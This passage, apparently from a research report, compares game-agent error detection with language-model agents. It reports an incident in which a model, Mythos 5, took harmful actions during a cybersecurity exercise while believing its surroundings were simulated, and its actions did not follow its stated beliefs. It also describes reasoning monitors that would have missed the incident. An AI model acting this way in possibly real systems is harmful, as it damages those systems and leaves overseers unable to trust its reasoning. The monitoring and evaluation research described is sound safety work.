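The belief also grew stronger during the run. Anthropic paused Mythos 5's run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Early on, up to 88% of answers acknowledged the possibility. By action 250 the share was about 15%, and later it was close to zero. It jumped to about 40% after the software condensed the model's record of the run for the second time, which suggests that the accumulated record helped sustain the belief. By analogy, a long run of favourable evaluations in MCTS can outweigh a late refutation, though nothing indicates that the language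 model was averaging anything.

Mythos 5 may not have believed what it wrote. When Anthropic replayed one point in the run with stronger evidence that the surroundings were real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its next actions hardly changed. Only an unambiguous statement that a system was real reliably changed what it did. Anthropic first reported that the models believed their surroundings were simulated, but now says it relied too heavily on the models' own statements.

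Language-model agents resemble game-playing agents least in how correcting a judgment affects behaviour. KataGo's evaluations guide its search, so correcting them can change its moves, but correcting what a language model writes about its situation may not change what it does.

### Consistency checks on forecasts

Researchers have tested consistency checks on language models more thoroughly than any other detection method developed for games, though mainly on forecasts and less on agents' plans. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built on the earlier chess checks. They asked models about related future events and tested the answers against ten rules of probability. One rule is that the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 1.

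They measured a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it. If a forecaster gives an event probability x and its opposite probability y, that profit is

−2 × ln(√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y))

For 50% and 60%, the result is 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. For 99% and 11%, which also add up to 110%, it is 0.057. The measure is therefore stricter when forecasts are close to certainty, which makes it well suited to finding confident misjudgments.

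Models whose forecasts contradicted each other less tended to be more accurate. For some rules, such as those for conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9, but other rules gave little information about accuracy. These correlations are across models, so they help someone choose a model but don't identify which of its forecasts are wrong.

Removing contradictions doesn't necessarily improve forecasts. Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts until they satisfied some of the consistency rules, but found no gain in accuracy and no lasting benefit on the other rules. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by training a small language model to read the reasoning behind several related forecasts and revise them together. Error is measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome.

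| Method | Change in forecasting error |
|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% |
| Smallest adjustment that removes every contradiction | −2.8% |
| Trained model without the reasoning | −2.7% |
| Untrained language model that removes every contradiction | +4.0% |

The full method removed 82–90% of the inconsistency, depending on the rule. Two methods removed all of it, but one of them made the forecasts worse. The improvement seems to come mostly from weighing the reasons for each forecast, and a game program's single number comes with no such reasons.

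Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances that a share price would move by various amounts. One model gave two non-overlapping ranges probabilities of 40% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67% instead of 78.33%. The profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting such inconsistencies varied by a factor of about 100 across the models, while forecasting error varied by only about 10%. The models still ranked similarly on both measures, with a correlation of 0.91.

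Models do better on simpler checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested reliably handled mutually exclusive and nested events. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which training on actual outcomes reduced contradictions, although the training did not target them.

Consistency checks have the same main limit here as in chess. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster can give one outcome a probability of 1 without contradicting itself, however wrong the forecast is. A mistaken but consistent plan would pass for the same reason.

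Anthropic compared evidence with and without its context, which was a kind of consistency check, and found a much larger contradiction than the forecasting studies did. But the researchers ran this check after the event, and they knew which question to ask.

### Independent verifiers

On some tasks, language-model judges share many of their mistakes, as Go networks do. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH. For a third of them, at least six of eight judges accepted the answer. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of one changed the share of correct submissions by at most 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change raised the share by up to 4.8 points. So the value of extra judges has to be measured separately for each kind of task.

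The coding agents were also optimistic about the same tasks. Before starting, all three models in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment made the same prediction, success or failure, for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the reviewers looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Having a model review another company's agent didn't remove the overconfidence either.

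A verifier can also repeat a mistake made by the agent it checks. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that its surroundings were simulated. A monitor that had only the raw outputs might have done better, given how the separate copies judged those outputs, but this is a guess because Anthropic reports no such test.

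### Probes of internal activity

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) used the language model's internal activity to predict whether an agent would succeed. One method followed how that activity changed over a run, and another read it at the moments when the agent chose an action. On tasks in three programming environments, both methods predicted success more accurately than methods based on the text the agent produced. The models were small, with at most about 14 billion parameters.

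This is more direct evidence than the channels in KataGo that responded to rings, which Wang and colleagues did not test as predictors of error. The agent study does not establish whether a probe trained on common failures would detect a rare and confident one. KataGo's output for predicting its own error probably misses the errors that rings cause.

Anthropic probed Mythos 5 and found weak signs of unstated doubt. One tool it used turns the model's internal activity into written descriptions. The model described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's description suggested that the surroundings were real. The tool sometimes produces false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

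### Adversarial testing

None of the agent studies described here trained an attacker against one fixed agent, as Wang and colleagues did in Go. Attackers trained against language models have tried to provoke harmful answers rather than confident misjudgments. We can only infer from Go that an attacker trained against a planning agent would find confident misjudgments, and that new ones would turn up after each repair.

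The closest measured result is that Anthropic's ordinary pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as that in the incidents. The tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that had no intended solution within its limits.

Anthropic has since built such exercises, and two newer models behaved better in them than Mythos 5 did. Whenever the newer models took harmful actions, they had first stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A simulated test can show how a model acts when it thinks nothing is real, but it can't easily show whether the model would recognise a real environment.
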